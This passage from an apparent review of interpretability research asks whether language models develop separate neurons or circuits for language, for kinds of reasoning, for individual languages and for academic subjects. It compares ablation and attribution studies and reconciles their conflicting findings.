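In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) had earlier varied the vocabulary while keeping the rules fixed. They trained networks of the same size on Othello games written in two or more artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They trained a probe to read the board from games in one language and tested it on games in another.

When the two languages shared no tokens, the probe labelled 53% of the squares correctly. A probe on the network's input layer scored 54%, which suggests that the two representations had almost no common format. Accuracy rose to 97% when the languages shared two or four tokens, apparently because the shared tokens aligned the two representations.

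Hua and colleagues didn't allow a rotation, which may be why their result seems to conflict with the close match between Classic and Iago. Their 53% should be compared with the similarity of 0.03 for Iago before rotation, and their languages might also have matched after one. Both results fit the conclusion of Csordás and colleagues that sharing depends on how inputs and outputs connect. The network uses the same directions when the same tokens mean the same squares, but it may build a similar board in different directions when they don't.

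A common representation did not guarantee that later learning in one language would transfer to the other. Hua and colleagues first trained networks only on games with the same three opening moves, which left them room to improve. They then continued training on more varied games in one language. The improvement did not carry over to the other language, even in networks with well-aligned board representations. It did carry over when they trained the network from the start to answer in a single common vocabulary.

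Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar limit in a network trained on seven geometric tasks about the positions of 5,075 cities. The tasks never conflict, since they all concern the same map. Park added 100 invented cities and continued training on one task at a time, mixed with the original data. When the network learned about the new cities through a task about angles, it could use them much better in the other tasks too, but when it learned about them through distances, it could use them only for distances. Tasks can therefore share a world model even if training on one of them doesn't update it for the others.

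Results may also differ between training runs. When Hua and colleagues trained a network on 20 languages, the languages formed clusters, and only languages in the same cluster shared a common board. The researchers could not control which languages ended up together. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, with one architecture and no more than two games. In another run, the games might diverge at a different layer, and a network trained on 20 games might group them in a way that can't be seen by studying pairs.

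They suggest that larger models may also switch between tasks through local, identifiable mechanisms. *Test, then Route* (2026) provides mixed evidence. It examined how language models follow an if-then rule in a prompt, which requires checking a condition and then selecting the corresponding answer. Across six languages, the models checked the condition in their middle layers, but the study's probes found no separate subspace for the selection that could be transferred from one prompt to another.

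## Do large language models have separate parts for language and for kinds of reasoning?

A network trained on two versions of Othello has clearly defined tasks, because each version has exact rules. A large language model may have to parse a sentence, recall a fact and work out what a character believes to predict a single word, so researchers looking for separate parts have to divide this work into tasks themselves. Several groups have taken their divisions from neuroscience, because language and reasoning in humans depend largely on different areas of the brain.

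### The hypothesis from neuroscience

A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, handles language in the human brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that this network does little else. In brain scans, these areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge about the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

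Reasoning also seems to depend on several brain networks. The multiple demand network is active during mathematics, logic and other demanding tasks. Another network is active when people infer what someone else believes, wants or intends, which psychologists call theory of mind. Han and colleagues also include a network for reasoning about physical events. Some neuroscientists dispute this view. Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that language can be separated from its use.

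Mahowald and colleagues distinguished between formal and functional competence in language models. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, for example knowing that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable although "a days" is not. Functional competence means using language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They argued that language models had largely mastered formal competence in English but were uneven at functional tasks. They suggested that a model would need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do. Designers could build in this separation, for instance by connecting a model to a calculator, or it could emerge during training.

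They called this idea speculation and accepted that a system without such a division could in principle behave the same way. Much of their evidence of weak reasoning came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which made mistakes when multiplying large numbers. Later models reason much better, which makes the hypothesis easier to test, because if good reasoning requires separate mechanisms, these models should have them.

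### A language network located with a brain-imaging method

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, and recorded the output of every layer. They treated each number in that output as a neuron, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 neurons. For each neuron they computed

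t = (mean activation on sentences − mean activation on invented words) / standard error of the difference

and selected the neurons with the highest values.

In ten of the models, the researchers then set between 0.125% and 1% of the neurons to zero. One model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when 1% of its language neurons were removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random neurons were removed. Removing 0.125% of the language neurons lowered scores on three sets of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random neurons.

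The selected neurons also behaved like the brain's language network on new kinds of input. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least to scrambled invented words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary language.

Using the same approach, AlKhamissi and colleagues found neurons specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in only four.

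Hanna and colleagues object that the method may have selected outlier neurons, whose removal damages a model in general. Random sets of neurons would contain few outliers, which would explain why removing those sets had so little effect. The objection is weaker when neurons are selected by t than by the raw difference in activation, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 20 also multiplies the standard error by 20 and leaves t unchanged. But an outlier that consistently responds slightly more to sentences could still be selected.

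The gibberish also suggests that the damage may have been too general. A model that produces "foxfool" can't explain a sum in words, even if its arithmetic is intact. The language tests give some evidence that the damage was selective, because judging grammar and sentiment suffered much more than two tests of inference. But a comparison with random neurons can't show whether the language neurons serve language specifically or are needed for everything the model does.

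### Circuits for form and function

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They chose five formal and five functional tasks.

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | Working out which person receives an object |
| Matching a pronoun to "hero" or "heroine" | Recalling which object is in a given box |
| Choosing between "never" and "ever" | Recalling the colour of an object |
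| Naming a category, such as "flower" for roses | Completing a year so that it is later than another |
| Giving the plural of an invented word | Naming the capital of a country |

If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits would overlap a lot with one another and very little with the functional circuits. The researchers measured both this overlap and cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the performance on one task a circuit from another task recovers.

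| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with functional ones. The largest overlaps were between circuits for tasks with similar content. The circuit for naming a country's capital overlapped by 0.43 with the circuit for the reverse question, and the circuits for the three tasks about people, boxes and colours overlapped by 0.27 on average. Grouping the tasks by overlap put the task about years with three of the grammatical tasks, and the task of naming categories with the tasks about people, boxes and colours.

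The functional tasks are written in words, so their circuits might overlap with the formal ones because they include parts used for reading. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without sentences, one with sums such as "25 + 3 =" and one that required copying random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so language in the questions isn't the main cause of the overlap.

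Much of the overlap between circuits came from feedforward layers, all of which appeared in every circuit. Leaving out the components and connections common to every circuit shrank each circuit by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. Formal circuits recovered some of the performance on other formal tasks but almost none on functional tasks, and functional circuits showed the reverse pattern. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks together.

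Both results can be true because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance on another task depends on which connections are shared. Suppose every circuit has 1,000 connections. Two formal circuits that share 260 have an overlap of 260 / 1,740, or 0.15, while a formal and a functional circuit that share 200 have an overlap of 200 / 1,800, or 0.11. The formal pair shares only 60 more connections. But if some of those 60 carry grammatical information to where the model chooses a word, one formal circuit can partly do the other's task. A functional circuit without them can't distinguish the two versions of a grammatical question, so it scores close to zero.

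In the published version, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them. The evidence is modest, since a faithfulness of 0.11 means a formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the full model's performance on another formal task. The separation was clearer with circuits built from whole components or from neurons, but these circuits were much larger. The study also left out social reasoning, because models of this size generally do it poorly.

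### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues tested a finer division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights. They made minimal pairs for 46 tasks in four domains. In the language tasks, "the actress" might become "the actresses". In formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and code, one number in a sum might change. One physical question is whether charcoal or a steel blade absorbs light, and one social question is how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. Average accuracy was similar in all four domains, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

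For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer. They then patched one task's neurons while the model performed a different task. The last two columns of the table give the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
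|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them, and patching lowered accuracy by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. All six models showed this pattern. But most of the important neurons for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

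The overall averages mostly describe formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks form 380 ordered pairs, compared with 200 for the other three domains combined. If each domain counts equally, the overlap within domains is about 11% and the drop in accuracy is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the drop is less than a third of the overall figure, and the difference between its own neurons and those of other domains was not statistically significant.

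Even within a domain, the overlap is low in absolute terms. If two tasks each have 1,000 important neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 229 of them, less than a quarter of each task's total. This is far above chance but too low to indicate a single set of neurons for formal reasoning. Each domain looks more like a group of tasks that share some of their important neurons. The large drops in accuracy suggest that the shared neurons are especially important, which is also how Hanna and colleagues explain their own results.

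Patching could make the domains look more separate than they are, because it misses neurons that a task requires equally on both versions of a question. But this doesn't fully explain the separation, because in the one model where Han and colleagues also replaced neuron activations with zeros and averages, the language neurons still had little effect outside language.

In the same model, replacing the activations of the neurons most important for a formal task with their averages lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 8.0 points. The same test within physical reasoning lowered accuracy on other tasks by only 1.8 points, and within social reasoning by 1.9. Most of the processing in these two domains must either involve other neurons as well or continue when these neurons stop carrying information.

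Ablating more neurons still harms the targeted domain most, but it also harms the others. When the top 5% of neurons were ablated instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points in the targeted domain and by 16.6 points in the others.

Han and colleagues also asked a model to describe, in free text, how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons set to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. With its physical reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with false conclusions. This looks like a classic double dissociation, but they tested one question on one model and removed the top 5% of neurons to make the effect visible.

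### Reasoning or similar wording?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. For example, physical questions mention materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore reflect the subject of a question rather than the reasoning it requires.

To check this, Han and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups, based only on which neurons the tasks shared. They repeated the clustering with several measures of how similar the prompts were, some of which use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or sentence). They then compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

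| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared important neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| The input embeddings of one of the models | 0.04 |

Grouping tasks by the neurons they share matches the domains much better than grouping them by wording. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. The coefficient was 0.14 when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures, so similar meaning may explain part of the grouping. Shared templates may also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout with two worked examples, but a shared layout should also have made the grouping by word counts match the domains better.

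Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence against the wording explanation. Han and colleagues posed the same kinds of arithmetic problem in symbols, such as "132 - 129 =", and in words, and found that both versions relied on many of the same neurons.

Measuring a model's activity without testing its effects can lead to a different conclusion. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that equations and ordinary sentences occupy separate regions of a model's activity. Mathematical word problems formed their own cluster, but a classifier trained to distinguish language from arithmetic labelled the word problems as language at every layer. A model's activity on a word problem may mostly reflect that it is reading text, even if a small number of neurons do arithmetic.

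As another control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. It got both versions of a question right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3 to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains. Those reasoning scores are below the 25% expected by chance because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

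This makes it unlikely that the tasks and the method would produce four domains regardless of the model. It is weaker evidence that the domains depend on the ability to reason, because the other models are also about 200 to 1,000 times as large. Attribution patching also detects little when a model does not respond to the difference between two questions. A better comparison would use a model of similar size to the others, before and after it learns to solve the tasks.

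### Why the two studies differ on grammar

Hanna and colleagues found no common language region, whereas Han and colleagues found that language neurons were the most selective of all. Yet the overlap among language tasks was higher in Hanna's study, at 15% compared with 9.9% in Han's. The studies differ much more in the overlap between language and everything else, which was 11% in Hanna's study and 1.0% in Han's.

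One reason is that the teams selected different amounts of the model. A circuit has to connect the input to the output and recover 85% of the model's performance, so it includes general-purpose components. Han and colleagues selected only the highest-scoring neurons, and scored them only at the last position before the answer. When they widened the selection to the top 5%, the overlap was about 14% within domains and 10% across them, close to Hanna's 15% and 11%. Connections and neurons aren't strictly comparable, but the similar figures suggest that the two teams may be describing the same organisation at different thresholds.

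The choice of tasks also matters. Five of Han's eight language tasks require a choice between singular and plural, including three versions of matching "this" or "these" to a noun. Both tasks therefore involve grammatical number in ten of the 28 pairs of language tasks, compared with one of the ten pairs in Hanna's study. These tasks may well share neurons for number but none with the rest of grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this explanation, since number agreement is one of the main kinds of syntactic agreement.

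The models also differ in size, and Han's had been further trained to follow instructions. Neither study varies these factors separately, so their effect is unknown. But both studies find a division between language and other abilities when they measure what the parts do. Hanna's circuits for formal tasks do better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and patching Han's language neurons mainly harms other language tasks.

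### Looking for modules without choosing the domains

The four domains in Han's study came from neuroscience, so the analysis could miss a division that nobody thought to test. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm find the groups. They recorded the activations of three models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on a varied collection of instructions. The algorithm then sorted the neurons and the texts into K matching groups at the same time, moving one neuron or text at a time to increase

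score = A × B

Here A is the average strength of the neurons' activations on the texts in their own group, after putting all neurons on a common scale. B measures how balanced the groups are:

B = K / [1/(u₁s₁) + … + 1/(uₖsₖ)]

where u and s are the numbers of neurons and texts in each group. Without B, the algorithm might put nearly everything in one group. For two groups in which u × s is 100 each, B is 100, but if the products are 190 and 10, B is only 19.

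Groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether the researchers asked for 10, 15 or 20. With 20 groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Using the average activity in each of 15 groups, a simple classifier identified the category of a new text with 82% accuracy in the largest model, compared with 79% for groups from a standard clustering method.

These groups are evidence of selectivity, but Yu and colleagues did not remove any of them and measure the damage, so they are not evidence of modules in the sense used here. The algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, so it can't detect neurons shared by two functions, and it would return K groups from any table of activations. The groups also depend on the texts. A collection of instructions contains plenty of code and essays, which may be why the groups resemble subjects and genres more than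 the brain's networks.

### Social reasoning, the weakest case

In Han's study, social reasoning has the lowest overlap within its domain and the smallest effect of patching. This may be because the tasks don't belong together. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested many of their tasks against brain activity, so they assigned them to domains based on what is generally known about each brain network. For social reasoning, they relied on the broad description of the theory of mind network. In one task, the model has to decide whether someone who gives orders is a boss or a subordinate, which it could do from the meaning of "orders" alone. If people don't use the theory of mind network for such questions either, the low overlap would be little evidence about whether models and brains are organised alike.

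Social reasoning may also overlap with language use. Pragmatics is understanding language beyond its literal meaning, as in recognising irony. In humans, it draws partly on the brain's theory of mind network, which is involved in reasoning about what other people think. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether language models also use the same parts for pragmatics and theory of mind.

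The first evidence came from performance alone. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind correlated with accuracy on pragmatics at 0.68. Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Common machinery would produce this pattern, but so would any general improvement that helps with both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside 20 of the models, using a larger set of contrasts than AlKhamissi and colleagues had. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look for them. In the matching control, a printed bus timetable has become outdated, and the model has to say what departure time the timetable gives. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. The researchers zeroed the neurons that best distinguished such stories, up to 1% of the total, and compared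 the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of neurons that barely distinguished them.

Averaged over all models and contrasts, removing the selected neurons harmed theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than removing the control neurons did. On the scale of the statistical analysis, accuracy on theory of mind fell by 0.25 compared with the intact model, 0.06 more than when the control neurons were removed. Accuracy on pragmatics fell by 0.30, 0.07 more than with the control neurons. General language scores did not clearly fall, but there was also no clear evidence that pragmatics suffered more than general language, so the selected neurons may not be specific to social reasoning.

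The effect also depended on the contrast. Stories about false beliefs and economic games accounted for most of it. The contrast built from ironic and deceitful remarks, which most resembles pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect, and the researchers cannot explain why.

In a further test on some of the models, removing neurons selected with the stories about beliefs and games harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Entity tracking means following where objects are as a text describes their movements. The story about Tom's keys also requires this, so the common part may track the keys without representing what Tom believes.

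## Why do some studies of language models find domain-specific neurons and others none?

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons with a strong preference for particular languages or for computer code, but none with a strong preference for any academic subject. They concluded from this that specialised neurons form only where the training text divides into clearly different kinds, as English and Chinese do. The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do, and the teams used different models, domains and methods.

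### Academic subjects compared with languages

Armstrong and colleagues examined three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They sorted multiple-choice questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They also collected passages of English, Spanish, Chinese and code. For each domain, they ranked the neurons by the fraction of each neuron's average activity that belongs to that domain, and set the top 2% to zero.

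For subjects, they measured the damage by the model's accuracy on the questions. For languages and code, they used the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means that this probability typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

| Result, range over the three models | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
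|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | None of 939,008 | 0.65 to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the matching domain | 12.1 to 18.1 points | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 points | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

The damage measured for random neurons has been subtracted from the damage figures. For 99% of neurons, no subject had a share above 0.388, where 0.25 would mean no preference.

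The effect was most extreme for Chinese in the largest model, where ablating the Chinese-specific neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats. This cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by 0.013 nats, which cuts that probability by about 1%. On average, ablating the neurons for a language or for code raised the loss on that domain more in the larger models, but the three models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so size may not be the reason.

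### The subject-level damage was not flat

In Armstrong and colleagues' study, ablating a subject's neurons reduced performance on that subject by 12 to 18 points more than ablating random neurons did, and on other subjects by only 3 to 8 points more. They nevertheless call the damage matrices for subjects flat. They also state that the ratio of average damage on the matching subject to average damage on the others never exceeded 2.4, but their own ranges contradict this. In the model where damage to other subjects averaged 3.1 points, damage to the matching subject averaged at least 12.1, a ratio of at least 3.9.

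One subject may account for much of this. The neurons selected for elementary science harmed every subject, and the researchers describe the other three sets as harming their own subject and the rest by similar amounts. But in the model with the ratio of at least 3.9, the averages are possible only if at least one set harmed its own subject by 9 points more than it harmed the others. The evidence therefore suggests some specialisation for subjects, though it is weak.

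The contrast with languages is also less direct than it looks in the table, because loss can rise without limit, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice questions seldom falls far below chance. A fairer comparison would measure loss on legal and medical passages in English.

### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the ablated models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written in English.

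| Neurons ablated | Accuracy, 1.5 billion weights | Accuracy, 3 billion weights | Accuracy, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Accuracy was 16 to 24 points lower after ablating the code neurons than after ablating random ones. The researchers call their figures for the smallest model conservative, but using random ablation as the baseline makes that model's drop look larger. The drop is 17.3 points relative to random ablation and 12 points relative to the intact model.

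Neurons that respond most to code also matter for mathematics in English. They had looked specialised for code partly because the damage matrix had no column for mathematics. Han and colleagues likewise found that arithmetic and code tasks share important neurons.

In the middle model, a Llama, ablating the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points more than ablating random neurons did, while the difference in the other two models was almost zero. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to how much Chinese mathematics was presumably in each model's training data. That explanation is doubtful because the smallest model is a Qwen2.5, and that family was trained mainly on English and Chinese, according to *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It should show the effect at least as strongly,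 but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. With 150 problems, a difference of 10 points could also be partly due to chance.

### The dispute over language-specific neurons

Armstrong and colleagues built on an earlier method for finding language-specific neurons, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It records how often each neuron's activation exceeds zero in each language, then rescales these frequencies to fractions p(1) to p(K) that add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of the fractions:

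H = −[p(1) ln p(1) + … + p(K) ln p(K)]

A neuron that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in four scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, provided they are often active in at least one language. But a neuron with a low score can still be active in more than one language. A neuron with fractions of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 scores 0.69, lower than the 0.94 for one with fractions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

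Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 models, which mainly made the models worse at predicting text in the matching language. They also had GPT-4 rate the largest model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while ablating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. French and Spanish were much less separable. Ablating the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, and ablating the French neurons lowered it to 2.50.

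In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) objected that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. They selected neurons by relevance instead, using a method that starts from the model's output and divides it backwards among the neurons that contributed to it. They kept neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few inputs for one language but not for others. After ablating each set in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, they measured accuracy on exam questions and combined two ratios:

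precision = D / (D + E) and recall = D / S

D is the drop in the target language, E is the largest drop in any other language, and S is the original accuracy in the target language. The final score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3% in Vietnamese and by 10.6 points in English. That gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a score of 0.47.

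| How the neurons were chosen | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of activity | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Relevance | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.078 |
| At random | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.153 |

Random neurons scored higher than the activity-based ones in every language, which supports the objection. But they also scored higher than the relevance-based neurons for Chinese, and ablating those relevance-based neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese.

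The activity-based neurons scored so low because ablating them did little damage, at most 1.2 points in any language. Exam questions may be a poor test of these neurons, because picking an answer from a list requires much less knowledge of a language than writing one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Le and Li also had a model rate open answers, ablating the activity-based Chinese neurons raised the Chinese rating from 2.37 to 2.67. Their intact model's ratings were already very low, however, which left little room for damage, and Tang and colleagues had used a model ten times as large.

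Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, and ablating those neurons was highly destructive. Selecting neurons by activity can therefore identify ones that a model needs to predict text in a language.

### Neurons for a language or for its written form

If specialised neurons follow differences in the text, they should depend on how a language is written. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by converting Hindi, Chinese and other languages to the Latin alphabet. When they repeated the activity-based selection on the converted text, the overlap between the neurons selected and those for the original script was usually below 0.3. The neurons for the converted text also had an overlap close to zero with those for English. Shuffling the words within sentences had much less effect, and for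 languages with distinctive scripts the overlap between the neurons for shuffled and original text often stayed above 0.7.

The larger models could translate much of the converted text, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the change. The neurons that were still selected after shuffling also mattered more to the model's performance. In a model with a billion weights, ablating them multiplied the perplexity (e raised to the loss in nats) of Hindi text by 2.79, while ablating neurons selected only for the normal word order multiplied it by 1.08.

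Similar texts also tend to share neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that Swedish and Danish share about three quarters of their supposedly language-specific neurons. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), the activity-based method had difficulty separating programming languages that closely resemble others, such as C# and Java.

Researchers got a similar result earlier when they tried to prune coding ability from Meta's OPT and Galactica models. They repeatedly removed the components whose activity differed most between code and general text, and measured how accurately the model still predicted each. On a scale where 0% means both abilities decline together, the larger models scored roughly 65 to 75%. When the task was to separate Python from other code, the larger models scored only 20 to 35% and the smaller ones 0 to 20%. Feedforward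 layers appeared more task-specific than attention layers.

### What the languages share

Strongly selective neurons make up about 1% of a model, so most of the processing could still be shared by all languages. Cui and colleagues looked for both shared and language-specific weights in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model further on English, Chinese and French and scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. The shared core was the weights with high scores in all three languages, and each language-specific set was the weights with high scores in only that language. The researchers then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

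Damaging the core stopped the models from working. In one model, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than guessing evenly among all the tokens the model knows. The models still worked after the language-specific lesions. The researchers also used each model's activity to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The core lesion reduced prediction accuracy by 60% on average. The language-specific lesions had smaller effects, mostly on predictions for speakers of the matching language. The English lesion affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

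This pattern fits a large shared core with some specialised parts. But a model that predicts text worse than chance has lost almost all its abilities, so its collapse is weak evidence of what the core normally does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest smaller lesions, and control lesions that remove other weights but impair the model equally.

### Subject-specific neurons found by attribution

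One study did find subject-specific neurons, in models close in size to those of Armstrong and colleagues. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion weights on three sets of legal questions and on mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. They scored each neuron with a version of attribution patching that estimates the effect of setting it to zero, then ablated the top 0.5% for each task.

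Ablating the neurons selected for a task usually reduced performance on that task to almost nothing, while ablating random neurons had a much smaller effect. Other tasks were largely unaffected in three models, but in two Qwen3 models nearly every task collapsed whichever set the researchers ablated. When they spared the neurons that appeared in all seven sets (316 of 5,529 in the smaller Qwen3 model), ablation mainly harmed the matching task in every model. The damage from ablating a small number of generally important neurons had hidden the specialisation of the rest.

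However, the neurons may be specific to a benchmark's format rather than its subject. The physics questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, but most of the ablated models scored below 3%. They had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. The intact models had this problem too. One scored 0.76% on the physics questions, and ablating random neurons in another raised its accuracy on Swiss law from 14.2% to 43.6%.

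### How both results can stand

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Billions of weights | Domains | Basis for selection | Specialisation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Up to 70 | Languages | Frequency of activity | Yes, with overlap between similar languages |
| Le and Li | 7 | Three languages | Relevance to the output | In two languages, partly |
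| Cui and colleagues | 7 to 14 | Three languages | Weight × gradient | Weak, alongside a shared core |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 | Subjects, languages, code | Average activity | Weak for subjects, strong for the rest |
| Onami and colleagues | 4 to 20 | Law, mathematics, medicine and others | Activation × gradient | Yes, in some models only after sparing shared neurons |
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Attribution on minimal pairs | Yes, weakest for social reasoning |

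Model size may contribute to the difference in findings, since small models answer hard questions less reliably and may lack mechanisms that larger ones use. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because researchers using attribution found task-specific neurons in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Nobody has yet used average activity to look for subject neurons in the models that Han and colleagues used.

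The choice of domains probably matters more. Questions on one academic subject can require very different operations. Armstrong and colleagues' quantitative group includes both formal logic and physics, and a biomedicine question may require recalling a fact, doing a calculation or drawing an inference. Han and colleagues instead grouped their tasks by the kind of reasoning involved. If neurons specialise in operations, several subjects will use the same neurons and no subject will have its own.

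Average activity can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one in every hundred tokens in biology questions and 0.1 on all other tokens, including those in the other three subjects. Its average is 0.149 for biology and 0.1 for each of the others, so its share for biology is 0.149 / 0.449, or 0.33. That is far below 0.60, even though the neuron is 50 times as active on the one token that may decide the answer. Attribution would find this neuron if its activation differed between the two inputs of a pair and the answer depended on it.

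Minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in one decisive detail, by contrast make tasks look more separate, because they miss neurons that a task uses equally on both inputs, such as those needed to read the question. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs, so they measured the separation between the neurons that carry the decisive detail and left out many of the neurons that all their tasks share.

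The number of neurons ablated also affects the comparison. In one model, Han and colleagues found that patching the top 0.1% did 9 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. The ratio fell to 4.7 with the top 1% and 2.6 with the top 5%. Armstrong and colleagues ablated 2%, and their subject-level ratio was at least 3.9 in one model. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Armstrong and colleagues tested each set of neurons on the domain used to select it, while Han and colleagues tested each set on other tasks. Still, the patterns of damage across domains may be more similar than the two studies' conclusions.

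A single model could therefore produce both results. Few or none of its neurons would be active mainly for one subject, but small sets of neurons would carry the details that determine its answers to sums or to questions about feelings. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, even though the tasks in both domains were in English, so the claim that specialised parts form only where the text is separable needs revising. They suggest instead that different computations separate because they would otherwise interfere with each other. The two domains differ somewhat in vocabulary, so a weaker version of the text explanation remains possible.

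### An experiment to separate the explanations

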